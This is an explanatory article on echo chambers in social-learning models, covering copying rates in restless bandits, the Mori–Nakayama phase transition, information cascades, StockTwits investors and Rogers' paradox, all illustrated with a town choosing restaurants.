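# Echo chambers in social learning: how copying can lock a population onto bad options

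## What the models contain and what "echo chamber" means in them

Social learning is learning from others instead of by one's own trial and error. In *Cognitive culture*, a review of the field, Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues (2011) describe it as a way to acquire valuable information with potentially little effort, but with the risk that the information is outdated, misleading or wrong for the person who copies it. Copying usually benefits the individual, but somebody has to find the good options first. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) restate an old worry that each individual would prefer to leave this search to someone else. Anthropologists, biologists, economists and physicists have all built models of this problem. In some of this work, "echo chamber" means a population that does worse because its members copy one another too much and search too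 little.

### A town choosing where to eat

Suppose the people in a town eat out once a week and can choose among fifty restaurants. The restaurants vary a lot in quality, and nobody can judge it from the street. Quality also changes over time, as when a chef leaves, an owner starts buying cheaper fish, or a dull restaurant hires someone good.

Researchers would call this a bandit, a choice problem with several options whose payoffs people learn only by trying them or by watching others. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, so each option is called an arm. Here the arms are restaurants and the payoff is how good the meal was. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) sets out the plain version, in which an agent picks one arm in each of a series of trials and tries to collect as much as possible in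 total while estimating what each arm pays. When payoffs change over time the bandit is restless, and what a diner learned in spring may be false by autumn. Simulations of restless bandits often have a hundred arms. In *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024), for example, most arms pay little and a few pay a lot. Simpler models have only good arms and bad ones.

A diner who has found a decent restaurant must choose each week between going back (exploitation) and trying somewhere new that might be better (exploration). Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, call this the "restaurant problem" and note that no single solution works in all environments. A diner who explores too often eats many bad dinners, but one who explores too rarely misses better restaurants. She makes greedy choices if she always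 picks the restaurant that looks best on what she knows now and never tries one just to learn about it. The exploration rate is how often agents try an option that their own record doesn't favor and nobody else recommends.

Suppose a diner's regular restaurant goes downhill. She can try an unfamiliar one, which is individual learning, or go where a neighbour goes, which is copying. The copying rate, usually written *p*, is the probability that an agent who needs an option copies instead of searching. With *p* = 0.9, nine out of ten diners in her position copy and one searches. Copying works well because the neighbour has already stopped going to the places that served bad dinners, so even a neighbour picked at random is a fairly good guide. But the neighbour may misremember the name, or the kitchen may have changed hands since the last visit. Such failures are called copying errors.

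### What agents see and whom they copy

Models differ in what agents can see of one another, and this explains some disagreements between papers. In *Social learning via actions in bandit environments* (2022), agents see one another's choices but not one another's payoffs, like someone who looks through a restaurant window and sees twenty people eating but can't tell whether they like the food. In other models, agents see both choices and payoffs, as when a neighbour says where she ate and how it was. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), each agent sees the entire history of choices and payoffs from all earlier agents.

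Psychologists make a related distinction between ways of learning from others. Morishita and Suzuki separate imitation, learning from what others do, from emulation, learning from what others get. Seeing payoffs is clearly more informative, but even a perfect record of them has no information about a restaurant that nobody has tried.

Then there is the question of whom to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) puts the number of strategies that researchers have documented at 26 or more. Three of them do most of the work in the models, and Taylor-Davies defines them exactly. An unbiased copier picks any other agent with equal probability. A conformist copier finds out what the majority is doing and picks someone from the majority. A copier of the fittest picks whoever has done best so far. (Doing best so far is a property of the person. The most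 successful diner in town may have been lucky, or may have eaten well last year at a place that has since declined.)

People often confuse the first two rules, because copying a random person also favours popular options. It does so only in proportion, though. A restaurant with 30% of the diners gets 30% of the copiers, and its share stays put on average. Conformist copying gives popular options more than their share. A standard model by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, which Rendell and colleagues reproduce, makes the difference precise. Each learner looks at three randomly chosen people. If a share *s* of the population uses an option now, the share in the next round is

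*s*′ = *s* + *D* · *s*(1 − *s*)(2*s* − 1),

where *D* is the strength of the conformist bias and *D* = 0 is unbiased copying. The last factor is negative whenever *s* is below one half, so any minority option shrinks, however good it is. If learners instead lean towards an option because of some merit of its own, with strength *B*, the formula becomes *s*′ = *s* + *B* · *s*(1 − *s*), and the option grows from any starting point. Take a new and better restaurant with 5% of the town's diners, and use the strengths that Rendell and colleagues plot. After one round it has 5% under unbiased copying, 2.9% under conformist copying (*D* = 0.5) and 6.4% when diners respond to the food (*B* = 0.3). These three figures are our own calculation.

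Learners can respond to merit in this way only if they can see payoffs or some stand-in for them, and even then they may not use them. Joseph, Riedl and colleagues (2025) found in *When Influence Misleads* that users of the trading platform eToro chose whom to copy mostly by popularity, although performance figures were available.

### From Pentland's traders to a definition

The computer scientist Alex Pentland, who studied the same platform, brought the phrase "echo chamber" into this literature. In *Beyond the Echo Chamber* (2013), he applied it to traders who copied one another so much that the same ideas kept recirculating, and who earned no more than traders working alone. One reason he gives is that ideas change slightly as they pass from person to person, so a trader who meets her own idea again may take it for independent confirmation and become too sure of it.

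Mori, Nakayama and Hisakado (2016), in *Phase transition of social learning collectives and "Echo chamber"*, took the term from Pentland but left out the psychology, so their agents have no opinions or confidence. Each agent either knows a good arm or does not, and those who do not either search or copy someone who does. In an echo chamber, wrong and outdated information spreads among the agents and performance drops severely. They classify a population as an echo chamber if the average share of its agents who know a good arm is less than 90% of what it would be in a very large population where everyone behaved the same way. For example, if a very large town would have 80% of its diners at good restaurants on a typical night, a small town with the same habits is an echo chamber when its own average is below 72%. In their simulations, populations in this state knew fewer than one good arm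 on average. At many moments they shared a single good arm, and at others they had none.

The 90% threshold is a convention, and the exact number doesn't matter. The choice of benchmark matters more, because it compares a small population with a large one that copies just as much, rather than with the same population copying less. The two comparisons usually agree, but in one case below they lead to different conclusions.

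### Agreeable views are a different problem

"Echo chamber" usually refers to politics or social media. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) finds four ideas behind that usage: homophily (people link up with others like themselves), the content people are exposed to, individual habits such as selective exposure, and group behaviour such as shutting out outsiders. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) defines the usual sense formally. A user is in an echo chamber if all the user's neighbours in the network hold views within some small distance of the user's own, and everything in the feed comes from those neighbours.

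The best contrast case is from finance, because the people in it had money at stake. In *Echo Chambers*, Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2023) studied about 400,000 users of StockTwits, a social network where investors post messages about shares and can label them bullish (the price will rise) or bearish (it will fall). Self-described bulls were five times as likely as self-described bears to follow a user who was bullish on the same stock. Over the next 50 days, a bull therefore saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish messages than a bear did.

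Some of that fivefold gap reflects users' general optimism and what was happening to the stock. When Cookson and colleagues compared users on the same stock on the same day and allowed for each user's fixed tendencies, declaring oneself a bull still raised the rate of following bulls by about 41%. The effect was nearly twice as large around earnings announcements, when new public information should have brought bulls and bears closer together. Bullish declarations preceded abnormal returns that were 1.9% lower over the following five trading days, and bearish ones preceded returns that were higher by the same amount. The shortfall was 2.3% for users whose recent newsfeed messages had all pointed one way. This is a correlation, and people who seek out agreement may be poorer investors for other reasons, but it fits the idea that one-sided information costs investors money.

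None of this has to happen in the restaurant town, where nobody avoids unwelcome news and a diner would be glad to hear of a better place. In the model of Mori and colleagues, any agent can copy any other, so there are no cliques. News of a better place is missing because nobody has looked for it. On StockTwits, the bears' arguments exist but the bulls are not reading them, so mixing the two groups would help. In a town that already shares everything, mixing would change nothing, and only more searching would help. Pentland's traders fall between these cases. They copied densely within their own group and rarely copied outsiders, according to MIT News (2014), so they had something to gain from outside.

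### Information cascades

An information cascade is another concept related to the echo chamber. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a situation in which it is optimal for an agent, or a sequence of agents, to ignore their own private information when choosing. Suppose a visitor has a friend's tip in favour of an empty restaurant but sees a crowd in the one next door. *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) gives joining the crowd as a commonly cited example. If the visitor decides that so many guests can hardly all be wrong and joins them, the next passer-by sees one more guest and never learns about the tip.

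In a cascade, people hold useful information, but their choices stop revealing it. If everyone in the queue had pooled their tips, they could have worked out the right answer. In the bandit models of the echo chamber, agents usually have no private tips, so pooling would yield nothing new. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the first problem as a failure to aggregate information and the second as a failure to generate it, though they add that a cascade can cause both, since people in a cascade also stop trying the alternative. A cascade may also settle on the better option and leave nobody worse off, whereas an echo chamber by definition involves a loss.

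### Losing track and locking in

Even within the bandit literature the phrase covers two failures, and they need different models.

One meaning of "echo chamber" is that a population loses track of the good options. Suppose a town's favourite restaurant goes bad. Everybody notices, but nobody knows another good one, so copying doesn't help, and with few people searching, the town may go a long time without finding one. This can happen only in a restless bandit, a model in which the options' payoffs change over time. It ends as soon as one searcher finds a good restaurant, because the discovery then spreads by copying.

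"Echo chamber" can also mean lock-in, where the population stays on an inferior option although a better one exists. This can happen even when payoffs never change. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, option *a* pays either 1 or −1, option *b* pays either 2 or −2, and a single trial by anyone reveals an option's payoff to all. If the early signs favour *a* and it turns out to pay 1, society can stay with *a* forever and never try *b*, which may pay 2, without anyone making an obvious mistake.

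Diners who have lost track know that they are eating badly, so if dissatisfaction drives people to explore, the problem partly corrects itself. Diners who have locked in are content because their restaurant is fine and everyone they know agrees, so no bad meal prompts them to look elsewhere. Locking in can also lead to losing track, because a town that has settled on a single place, good or merely adequate, has no fallback when that place declines.

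### Three awkward cases

Suppose everyone in a town eats at the best restaurant. Economists would call this a herd, meaning that from some point on everyone behaves alike, and in this case the herd is right. Unanimity alone does not make it an echo chamber. That depends on what happens after the chef leaves, which in turn depends on how many people then try other restaurants. Tonight's seating doesn't show this, so Mori and colleagues define an echo chamber by a long-run average instead of a snapshot.

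Suppose half the town strongly prefers the restaurant at the harbour, the other half the one at the mill, and neither half listens to the other. The two halves are echo chambers by the social-media definition, but they may not be by the bandit definition. If both restaurants are good, the town keeps two good options in use. When one closes, people who know the other can tell the rest, provided the two halves are willing to talk by then.

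Very small towns are the hardest case for the numerical test. Suppose a town has ten diners and one good restaurant at any time, a search succeeds one time in ten, copying always succeeds if anyone knows the good restaurant, and the good restaurant goes bad about once in ten rounds. By our own calculation, using the formula of Mori and colleagues for a single good arm, an average of 50% of the diners know the good restaurant when nobody copies. At a copying rate of 0.44, which is about the best rate for this town, 72% know it. A very large town with the same copying rate would reach 83%. Since 72 is only about 86% of 83, the small town fails the test and counts as an echo chamber, even though copying has helped it a great deal and copying less would make it worse off. The gap comes from the town's size, so a claim that a population copies too much should rest on a comparison with the same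 population copying less.

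## How heavy copying makes a population lose track of good options

Mori and colleagues' 2016 model is about the simplest in which copying can make a whole population lose track of good options. Its agents always know whether their own option is good, and they never prefer a worse option to a better one. They do badly only because at times nobody knows a good option, so there is none to copy.

### The rules, turn by turn

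There are *N* agents and a very large number of arms. At any time, *M* arms are good and give a reward of 1, and the others give 0. Each agent remembers one arm.

Each turn, one randomly chosen agent acts. If she knows a good arm, she uses it and collects the payoff. If she doesn't, she looks for one. With probability 1 − *p* she searches on her own, and succeeds with probability *q_I*. With probability *p* she copies, and succeeds with probability *q_O* if at least one agent knows a good arm. If nobody does, copying always fails. A failed attempt ends her turn.

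Each good arm then goes bad with probability *q_C*/*N*, and when one does, a new good arm appears somewhere else, unknown to everyone. The agents who were using the old arm notice at once and have to start looking again.

A round is *N* turns, so each agent acts once per round on average. Dividing *q_C* by *N* gives an arm a lifetime of 1/*q_C* rounds, or *N*/*q_C* turns, so its lifetime in rounds doesn't depend on population size. *Phase transitive behavior of social learning collectives in restless multi-armed bandit game* (Mori and Nakayama, 2017) gives the chance that an arm goes bad within one round as 1 − e^(−*q_C*) for a large population.

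An uninformed agent's turn ends in a successful copy with probability *A* = *p* · *q_O* if there is someone to copy, and in a successful search with probability *B* = (1 − *p*) · *q_I*. Heavy copying means a large *A* and a small *B*.

Most of the numbers below come from an imaginary town with 100 diners and one good restaurant at a time. A search succeeds one time in ten (*q_I* = 0.1), and copying always works if anyone knows the place (*q_O* = 1). We set *q_C* = 0.3, so a good restaurant lasts a little over three rounds on average. We calculated all figures for this town from the published formulas, except where we say we changed the rules.

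### Why copying looks harmless in a very large town

Suppose first that the population is so large that somebody always knows a good arm. Let *x* be the share of agents who know one. In each round the uninformed agents, a share 1 − *x*, become informed at rate *A* + *B*, while the informed ones lose their arm at rate *q_C*. The two flows balance when (1 − *x*)(*A* + *B*) = *q_C* · *x*, which gives

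*x* = (*A* + *B*) / (*q_C* + *A* + *B*).

Since *A* + *B* equals *q_I* + *p*(*q_O* − *q_I*), if a copy is more likely to succeed than a search, the share *x* in this formula rises with *p*, however high *p* already is. In the example, 25% of a very large population knows the good restaurant if nobody copies, 71% if uninformed diners copy 72% of the time, and 77% if they copy 99% of the time.

The formula breaks down at *p* = 1. If nobody ever searches, then once the only good restaurant in a finite town fails, nobody will ever know of a good one again. Mori and Nakayama exclude this case because the system then stops changing. The interesting case is a finite town with *p* just below 1, where a few people still search.

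### When nobody knows

With one good arm, the problem has an exact solution. Its key quantity is *P*(0), the share of time when no agent knows the good arm. Two waiting times determine *P*(0).

Start from a moment when nobody knows. Whichever agent gets the next turn is uninformed, and her turn produces a discovery with probability *B*, since copying is useless. So the town waits about 1/*B* turns for a discovery. (Slightly longer, because the new arm may go bad in the very turn in which she finds it.) From then on somebody knows the arm until it goes bad, which takes *N*/*q_C* turns on average. The town alternates between these two states, and the share of time it spends in ignorance is the first wait divided by the sum of both:

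*P*(0) = *q_C* / (*q_C* + (*N* − *q_C*)*B*).

When *p* = 0.99, only one turn in a hundred is a search and only one search in ten succeeds, so a discovery takes about 1,000 turns, or ten rounds. A good restaurant lasts about 333 turns. Three out of four therefore close before any diner finds them, and the town spends 75% of its time with no one to copy. When *p* = 0.72, a discovery takes about 36 turns and the town has no one to copy only 10% of the time.

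The average share of informed agents follows from the same balance as before, except that copying now contributes nothing while nobody knows:

*E*(*x*) = (1 − *q_C*/*N*)(*A* + *B* − *A* · *P*(0)) / (*q_C* + (1 − *q_C*/*N*)(*A* + *B*)).

As *N* grows, *P*(0) and *q_C*/*N* both approach zero, and the formula approaches the one for a very large population. For the town of 100, the full formula gives the following.

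| Copying rate *p* | Discoveries per arm lifetime | Time when nobody knows | Informed on average, *N* = 100 | Informed, infinite population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 3% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 17 | 6% | 61% | 65% |
| 0.72 | 9.3 | 10% | 65% | 71% |
| 0.90 | 3.3 | 23% | 58% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 1.7 | 38% | 48% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 75% | 19% | 77% |

Copying helps the town a great deal at first. Even at *p* = 0.95, diners do almost twice as well as they would if everyone searched alone. The collapse comes late because it depends on how much searching remains. Going from *p* = 0.50 to 0.72 removes less than half of the searching, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes nine tenths of what is left. That second increase raises an uninformed diner's chance of success when there is someone to copy only from 0.91 to 0.991. Above a copying rate of about 0.985, the town does worse than if nobody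 copied.

The 19% in the last row is an average, and the share of informed diners on a given evening is rarely close to it. While somebody knows the restaurant, word spreads within a few rounds and 77% of the diners are informed on average, as many as in an infinite town. The rest of the time, nobody is informed. *Optimal Learning Dynamics of Multi Agents in Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Nakamura and colleagues, 2020) describes this as an oscillation between a state in which almost all agents know a good arm and one in which none does. An observer who visited while the restaurant was known would see information spreading very well and would have no reason to recommend less copying.

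### How many searchers a town needs

*P*(0) depends almost entirely on one number. If all *N* agents stayed ignorant throughout the lifetime of one good arm, they would make, on average,

*N*(1 − *p*)*q_I* / *q_C*

independent discoveries of it. Call this number *R*. The share of time in ignorance is then very nearly 1/(1 + *R*), so *R* has to be well above one. At *R* = 1 the town is ignorant half the time. At *R* = 9 it is ignorant a tenth of the time.

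*R* depends on *N* and 1 − *p* only through their product, so it depends on the number of searchers, whatever their share of the population. With the example's values for *q_I* and *q_C*, reaching *R* = 9 takes 27 agents who would search on their turn if nobody knew. That is more than a quarter of the diners in a town of 100, but only one in 370 in a city of 10,000. The same copying rate can therefore do serious harm in a small population and little in a large one. At *p* = 0.90, a village of ten has 19% of its diners informed, less than the 24% it would have without any copying. A town of 100 has 58%, and a town of 1,000 has 73%, close to the 75% of an infinite population.

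Faster change has the same effect as a smaller population, because *q_C* is in the denominator. If good restaurants lasted a third as long, the town would need three times as many searchers to be ignorant as rarely as before. Harder searching also acts like a smaller population. The towns most at risk are therefore small ones where good restaurants are hard to find and don't stay good for long.

These 27 searchers are enough to avoid most of the loss, but a large population would ideally have more. Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, derived the copying rate that maximises the group's total payoff. Their formula gives 0.43 for ten agents, 0.72 for 100 and 0.89 for 1,000, so as the population grows, the ideal number of searchers rises (about six, 28 and 108) while their share falls. Nakayama and colleagues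 also prove that agents who each pursue their own payoff copy more than the ideal rate whenever some copying is good for the group.

### Where the echo chamber begins

The 90% threshold of Mori and colleagues can now be converted into a copying rate. Under heavy copying, a population falls short of a very large one almost entirely because of the time it spends in ignorance, so it fails the test when *P*(0) is above roughly a tenth, or *R* is below roughly nine. The village of ten in the previous section had an *R* of 5.6 and failed even though it copied at its best rate.

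The town of 100 becomes an echo chamber at *p* ≈ 0.74, slightly above its best copying rate of 0.72. The curve is flat around the peak, so at *p* = 0.75 the town's informed share is only about a tenth of a percentage point below its maximum, which is too small a loss to call the copying excessive.

Mori and Nakayama (2017) define an echo chamber differently, as a population that copies more than the group-best rate and earns a payoff more than 10% below the payoff at that rate. By this definition, the town becomes an echo chamber at *p* ≈ 0.90. This definition is the better guide to whether people copy too much, because it compares the town's payoff with what the same town would earn at the group-best rate.

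### Several good restaurants

When there are *M* good arms, copying also affects how informed agents are distributed among them. In the model, a searcher is equally likely to land on any good arm. A copier adopts the arm of an agent who already has a good one, so an arm with thirty users attracts three times as many copiers as an arm with ten.

Rich-get-richer processes of this kind are common, and *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* is a standard review of them. If papers gained citations only in proportion to those they already had, a new paper could never receive its first. Models usually avoid this by adding a constant to every paper's count. In the bandit, individual search has the same effect, since it gives a newly opened restaurant its first customers.

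The outcome is a Yule distribution, named after the statistician Udny Yule. It has many arms with few or no users and a few arms with huge crowds. Mori and colleagues show that, when *N* and *M* are both very large, the share of arms with *k* users falls off roughly as *k* to the power −(1 + *γ*), where

*γ* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*q_I* / (*p* · *q_O*) = 1 + *B*/*A*.

As people copy more, *γ* gets closer to 1 and the distribution becomes more lopsided. With the example's search and copying success rates and *p* = 0.50, the exponent 1 + *γ* is 2.1. The power-law review uses the same exponent for American wealth and calculates that the top 20% of holders then own about 86% of the total. Similarly, the most popular 20% of restaurants should have roughly 86% of the customers, at least among restaurants with an appreciable number of guests.

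Mori and colleagues found that this system has a phase transition, a sharp change in its behaviour at a particular value of *p*. Its position can be worked out in a few steps (the argument is our own, but it arrives at their result). In a steady state, a fraction *q_C* of the informed agents lose their arm in each round, and equally many agents become informed. A share *A*/(*A* + *B*) of these newcomers are copiers, who divide in proportion to the existing crowds. Each crowd therefore grows by about *q_C* · *A*/(*A* + *B*) of its own size per round, and the square of its size grows at twice that rate. Meanwhile arms go bad, and shed their whole crowd, at rate *q_C*. The average squared crowd settles at a finite value only if the growth is slower than the loss, which requires 2*A* < *A* + *B*, or simply *A* < *B*. The boundary *A* = *B* corresponds to the copying rate

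*p_c* = *q_I* / (*q_I* + *q_O*).

The transition happens when successful copies become as frequent as successful searches. At that point *γ* = 2, so the exponent 1 + *γ* is 3, which is also the boundary for an infinite mean square given in the power-law review.

The squared crowd matters because it determines how much the number of informed agents fluctuates. When an arm with *k* users goes bad, *k* agents lose their knowledge at once. Below the transition, no single arm has enough users for this to matter much in a large population, and the variance of the number of informed agents is proportional to *N*. Making the population a hundred times larger therefore makes fluctuations in the informed share ten times smaller. Above the transition, the variance grows faster than *N*, as *N* to the power 3 − *γ*. With *γ* = 1.1, the same increase in population shrinks these fluctuations by only about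 a fifth, by our calculation. Simulations by Mori and colleagues reproduced the change from ordinary to outsized fluctuations.

The model also has a critical population size, *N_s*. In populations larger than *N_s*, the expected number of informed agents keeps rising with *p*. In smaller ones, the agents tend to share one good arm when copying is above the transition. The logarithm of *N_s* is proportional to 1/(*γ* − 1), which equals *A*/*B*, so *N_s* grows exponentially with *A*/*B*. In the example, *A*/*B* is 10 at *p* = 0.50 and 90 at *p* = 0.90. If the proportionality holds over that range, a critical size of ten agents at *p* = 0.50 would become a billion at *p* = 0.90. So when copying is heavy, practically any real population is smaller than *N_s*, and its members can be expected to crowd onto one arm.

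### Crowding is not yet an echo chamber

The echo chamber begins at a much higher copying rate than the transition. In the example, the transition is at *p* = 0.09, but a population that copies at five times that rate still does very well.

A town with several good restaurants falls into ignorance less often than a town with only one, because a single closure wipes out everyone's knowledge only if all the informed diners eat at the same place. Once nobody knows a good place, both towns escape at the same speed, since only a successful search helps and its probability is *B* in each. The single-restaurant formula is therefore a worst case. Even then, the town of 100 at *p* = 0.50 has 61% of its diners informed, about 95% of the share in an infinite population. So although this town is well past the transition, it isn't an echo chamber by either definition, however many good restaurants it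 has.

A population also doesn't have to be larger than *N_s* to be safe. Ten thousand diners who all eat at the only good restaurant are as crowded as they can be, but at *p* = 0.90 they lose almost nothing, because when the restaurant closes someone finds the next one within about a hundred turns, or a hundredth of a round. Crowding makes the whole population lose its knowledge at the same time, but how much harm this does depends on how soon someone finds another good option, and so on the number of searchers.

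Mori and Nakayama note that with one good arm there is no phase transition, because informed agents have only one arm to crowd onto. The payoff still falls at high *p*, for the same reason as with many arms. An echo chamber can therefore form in a finite population with too few searchers even without the phase transition, which occurs only in large systems with many good options.

### What depends on the assumptions

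In the model of Mori and colleagues, all good arms have the same payoff, so a population can lose track of them but can't lock in on a mediocre one. Arms with unequal payoffs need a different analysis. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) separates two ways copying loses knowledge, through imperfect copies in a fixed world and through outdated copies in a changing one. In Mori and colleagues' model the world changes, but the copies are neither garbled nor outdated. Knowledge disappears because the good arm it was about no longer exists and nobody has found another.

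This is possible because agents in the model never copy a bad arm. Both parts of this assumption make copying look better than it probably is.

In the model, a diner who copies succeeds with probability *q_O* whether one of her neighbours knows the good restaurant or ninety do, as if an informed diner had put up a notice in the market square. Nakayama, Nakamura and colleagues discuss a more natural rule, in which copying succeeds in proportion to the share of informed agents, as it would if she asked one random neighbour. They couldn't solve that version analytically, but report that in simulations it seems to behave like the original with a smaller *q_O*.

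The informed share can be much lower under the proportional rule, because a first discovery spreads slowly when almost everyone a diner might ask is still uninformed. We calculated the steady state for the town of 100 by following the number of informed diners from one closure to the next. At *p* = 0.72 the informed share is about 30%, compared with 65% under the original rule, and at *p* = 0.99 it is about 7% instead of 19%. At *p* = 0.50 it is about 31%, only slightly above the 25% that pure search gives. The good restaurant closes about every three rounds, so news that starts with one person doesn't have time to spread far. With longer-lived restaurants the two rules would differ less.

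*Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (Lévy, Pęski and Vieille, 2022) models agents who don't immediately recognise a bad option. There are two actions, one of which is right, and the right one occasionally switches. Each new agent sees a sample of earlier agents' actions, without knowing when they were taken, and can pay for a private signal about which action is right now. When switches are rare, the population typically settles into a consensus. After a switch, it stays in the old consensus for some time and then moves to the new one very quickly.

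Strangely, better private information can make this worse. If the signal is perfect, everyone who pays for it at a given time gets the same answer and does the same thing, so once a majority has formed there is no stray dissent that might alert others to a later change. A unanimous sample then tells a newcomer little about whether the consensus is still right. In this case agents end up no better off than a lone decision maker who can't observe anyone. (Somewhat noisy signals can do better, because the mistakes keep some variety alive.)

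This result matters here because the population in Lévy and colleagues' model is infinitely large. In the model of Mori and colleagues, a large enough population eliminates the problem at any copying rate below one, but this assumes that agents don't pass on arms that have already gone bad. If they do, a larger population doesn't solve the problem, because large populations can be out of date too.

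Another assumption, that the copying rate is fixed, works in the opposite direction. An agent whose copy fails waits for her next turn, when she will probably copy again. At *p* = 0.99, diners in an ignorant town ask people who know nothing on 99 turns out of 100. Real diners would presumably notice that copying was failing. Suppose instead that every diner copies first and, if the copy fails, searches in the same turn. Then everyone searches when nobody knows, a discovery takes about ten turns instead of 1,000, and the town is ignorant only 3% of the time. By our calculation, 75% of the diners are informed, compared with 65% at the best fixed rate. Some of this gain comes from the second attempt, but most of it comes from searching exactly when there is nothing useful to copy.

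A population loses track of good options only if agents copy heavily and keep copying when copying fails, either out of habit or because they can't tell that it has failed. In the model, agents can always tell, because payoffs are 0 or 1 and they see their own. Failing to notice would be a much more serious problem where payoffs are noisy or a bad option looks fine for a while.

Finally, the model has no network. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2023), in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, study agents who have particular neighbours. The agents choose between two actions, and which one pays more is randomly redrawn at random times. Strong links, such as those between family members or close colleagues, transmit everything about a neighbour's actions and payoffs, and also give agents a reason to act alike. Weak links transmit information only occasionally.

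If all links are strong and the environment changes quickly enough, the population does only slightly better in the long run than if it chose at random. Everyone adopts the currently better action, so when the other one becomes better, nobody is using it and the population can learn of the change only when someone occasionally tries it by mistake. Small communities with weak links to the rest can fix this, because some of them keep using the other action and the majority learns from them when it becomes better. The best network that Acemoglu and colleagues find has a large, strongly linked centre and a fringe of such communities.

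Strong links perform badly partly because agents in the basic version are assumed to maximise their current payoff and never search deliberately. A little deliberate search, as Mori and colleagues assume, would let a large, well-connected population recover too. Separate communities help only if there is another good option for them to preserve. In the town with a single good restaurant, splitting the diners into groups would not help when it closes, because no group could have known of another good one. Splitting them could help if there were several good restaurants, as with the harbour and the mill.

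## Whether self-interested agents copy too much

So far the modeller has set one copying rate for everyone. Real diners would choose their own, and a self-interested diner has a reason to leave the searching to others, since a neighbour's discovery is as useful to her as one she makes herself. The town of 100 does best when uninformed diners copy 72% of the time, but diners who choose for themselves might copy more than that.

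### Rogers' paradox

The best-known answer comes from the anthropologist Alan Rogers. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) showed that culture need not, on average, raise people's fitness, meaning their success at surviving and reproducing, just because natural selection produced the human capacity for it. Many evolutionary thinkers in the 1980s had reasoned that it must. Rogers's counterexample is an imaginary species, the snerdwump, whose environment changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves which behavior suits the current environment, which takes time or energy or puts them in danger. Others copy a member of the previous generation.

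Rogers makes three assumptions about fitness:

- A searcher's fitness depends on the costs and benefits of searching, and not on what anybody else does.
- When copiers are rare, they do better than searchers. Nearly everyone they might copy has just checked the environment, and they get the information without paying for it. (Copying has to be cheap enough for this, and the environment has to change slowly enough.)
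- When everybody copies, copiers do worse than a searcher would. Nobody is checking the environment, so the information gets older every generation until it is worthless.

Natural selection favours whichever way of learning currently does better, so copying spreads while it beats searching. But each new copier leaves one fewer searcher to learn from, and copying stops spreading when copiers and searchers do equally well. Searchers are still only as fit as they were before copying existed, and copiers are now no fitter than searchers, so the species is no better off than it was without culture. Later writers call this Rogers' paradox.

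In Rogers's formal version of the argument, the environment has two possible states, and one behaviour suits each. The right behaviour adds *b* to fitness and the wrong one subtracts *b*. In each generation a disturbance occurs with probability *u*, after which both states are equally likely. A searcher always finds the right behaviour, but searching uses up a share *c* of the benefit, so she gains *b*(1 − *c*).

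A copier's behaviour goes back, perhaps through a chain of other copiers, to somebody who searched. If a share *p* of the population copies, the chance that this search happened τ generations ago is *p*^(τ−1) · (1 − *p*). The behaviour is still worth *b* if nothing has disturbed the environment since, which has probability (1 − *u*)^τ. Otherwise it is no better than a guess, and a guess is worth zero on average. If copying is free, adding up over all τ gives a copier an expected gain of

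*b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

This falls steadily as *p* rises and reaches zero at *p* = 1. Suppose that searching uses up 30% of the benefit and the environment is disturbed once in twenty generations. With *b* = 1, Rogers' formulas give the following.

| Share who copy | Gain to a copier | Gain to a searcher | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
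| 62% | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 88% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Copying benefits this population up to a point. With 62% copying, the average gain is about 16% higher than with none. But at 62% a copier still earns 0.88 and a searcher 0.70, so more individuals switch to copying. Each switch makes everyone else's copied information a little older, but this harm to others doesn't reduce the switcher's own earnings. Copying spreads until it reaches 88%, where the average gain is no higher than with no copying.

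The last two rows describe a population pushed past the equilibrium. *The forces at hand* (2026) simulated such a case. Its agents have a trait that sets how much attention they give to others. When the trait evolved, the most attentive quarter had an average fitness of 19.9, against 19.7 for the least attentive quarter. When the simulation held everyone at full attention, the population's fitness was three points lower than that of a population whose members ignored each other completely, because nobody was producing any information to pass on.

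Rogers took human culture to be obviously useful, since it has let people live far outside the habitats of their primate ancestors, and inferred that his model must leave out something that explains why. He named four candidates. Agents in the model don't prefer to copy successful individuals, have no bias towards useful behaviours, never improve what they have copied, and don't consider how good the available information is before deciding whether to copy or search.

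### What would raise the equilibrium

Searchers earn the same payoff however many others copy, and copying spreads until copiers earn no more than that. A better way of choosing whom to copy lets copying spread further but leaves the final payoff unchanged, at least if a population of pure copiers would still fall out of date. Copying therefore makes the population better off only if it also raises the searchers' payoff. Nakayama and colleagues credit Boyd and Richerson with this reply. If copying only helps by avoiding the fitness lost to individual learning, we should expect no gain in average fitness, but there is a gain when copying also reduces that loss or makes individual learning more accurate.

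Rogers assumes that every searcher has the same cost, although people differ in how easily they find things out. Le works through a version in which people can either find out a fact for themselves or ask a language model trained on what people write. If the language model copies its training text perfectly, the formulas and the result are the same as Rogers'. With the cost and rate of change used in the table above, average payoff rises at first and then falls back to 0.70 as more people rely on the language model. When costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, which leaves their average at 0.3, average payoff settles at 0.84. People who find searching hard end up better off because those who find it easy keep searching. The claim that nobody ends up better off therefore depends on equal costs. Free-riding still occurs when costs differ, and the person who is indifferent between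 searching and asking still gains nothing.

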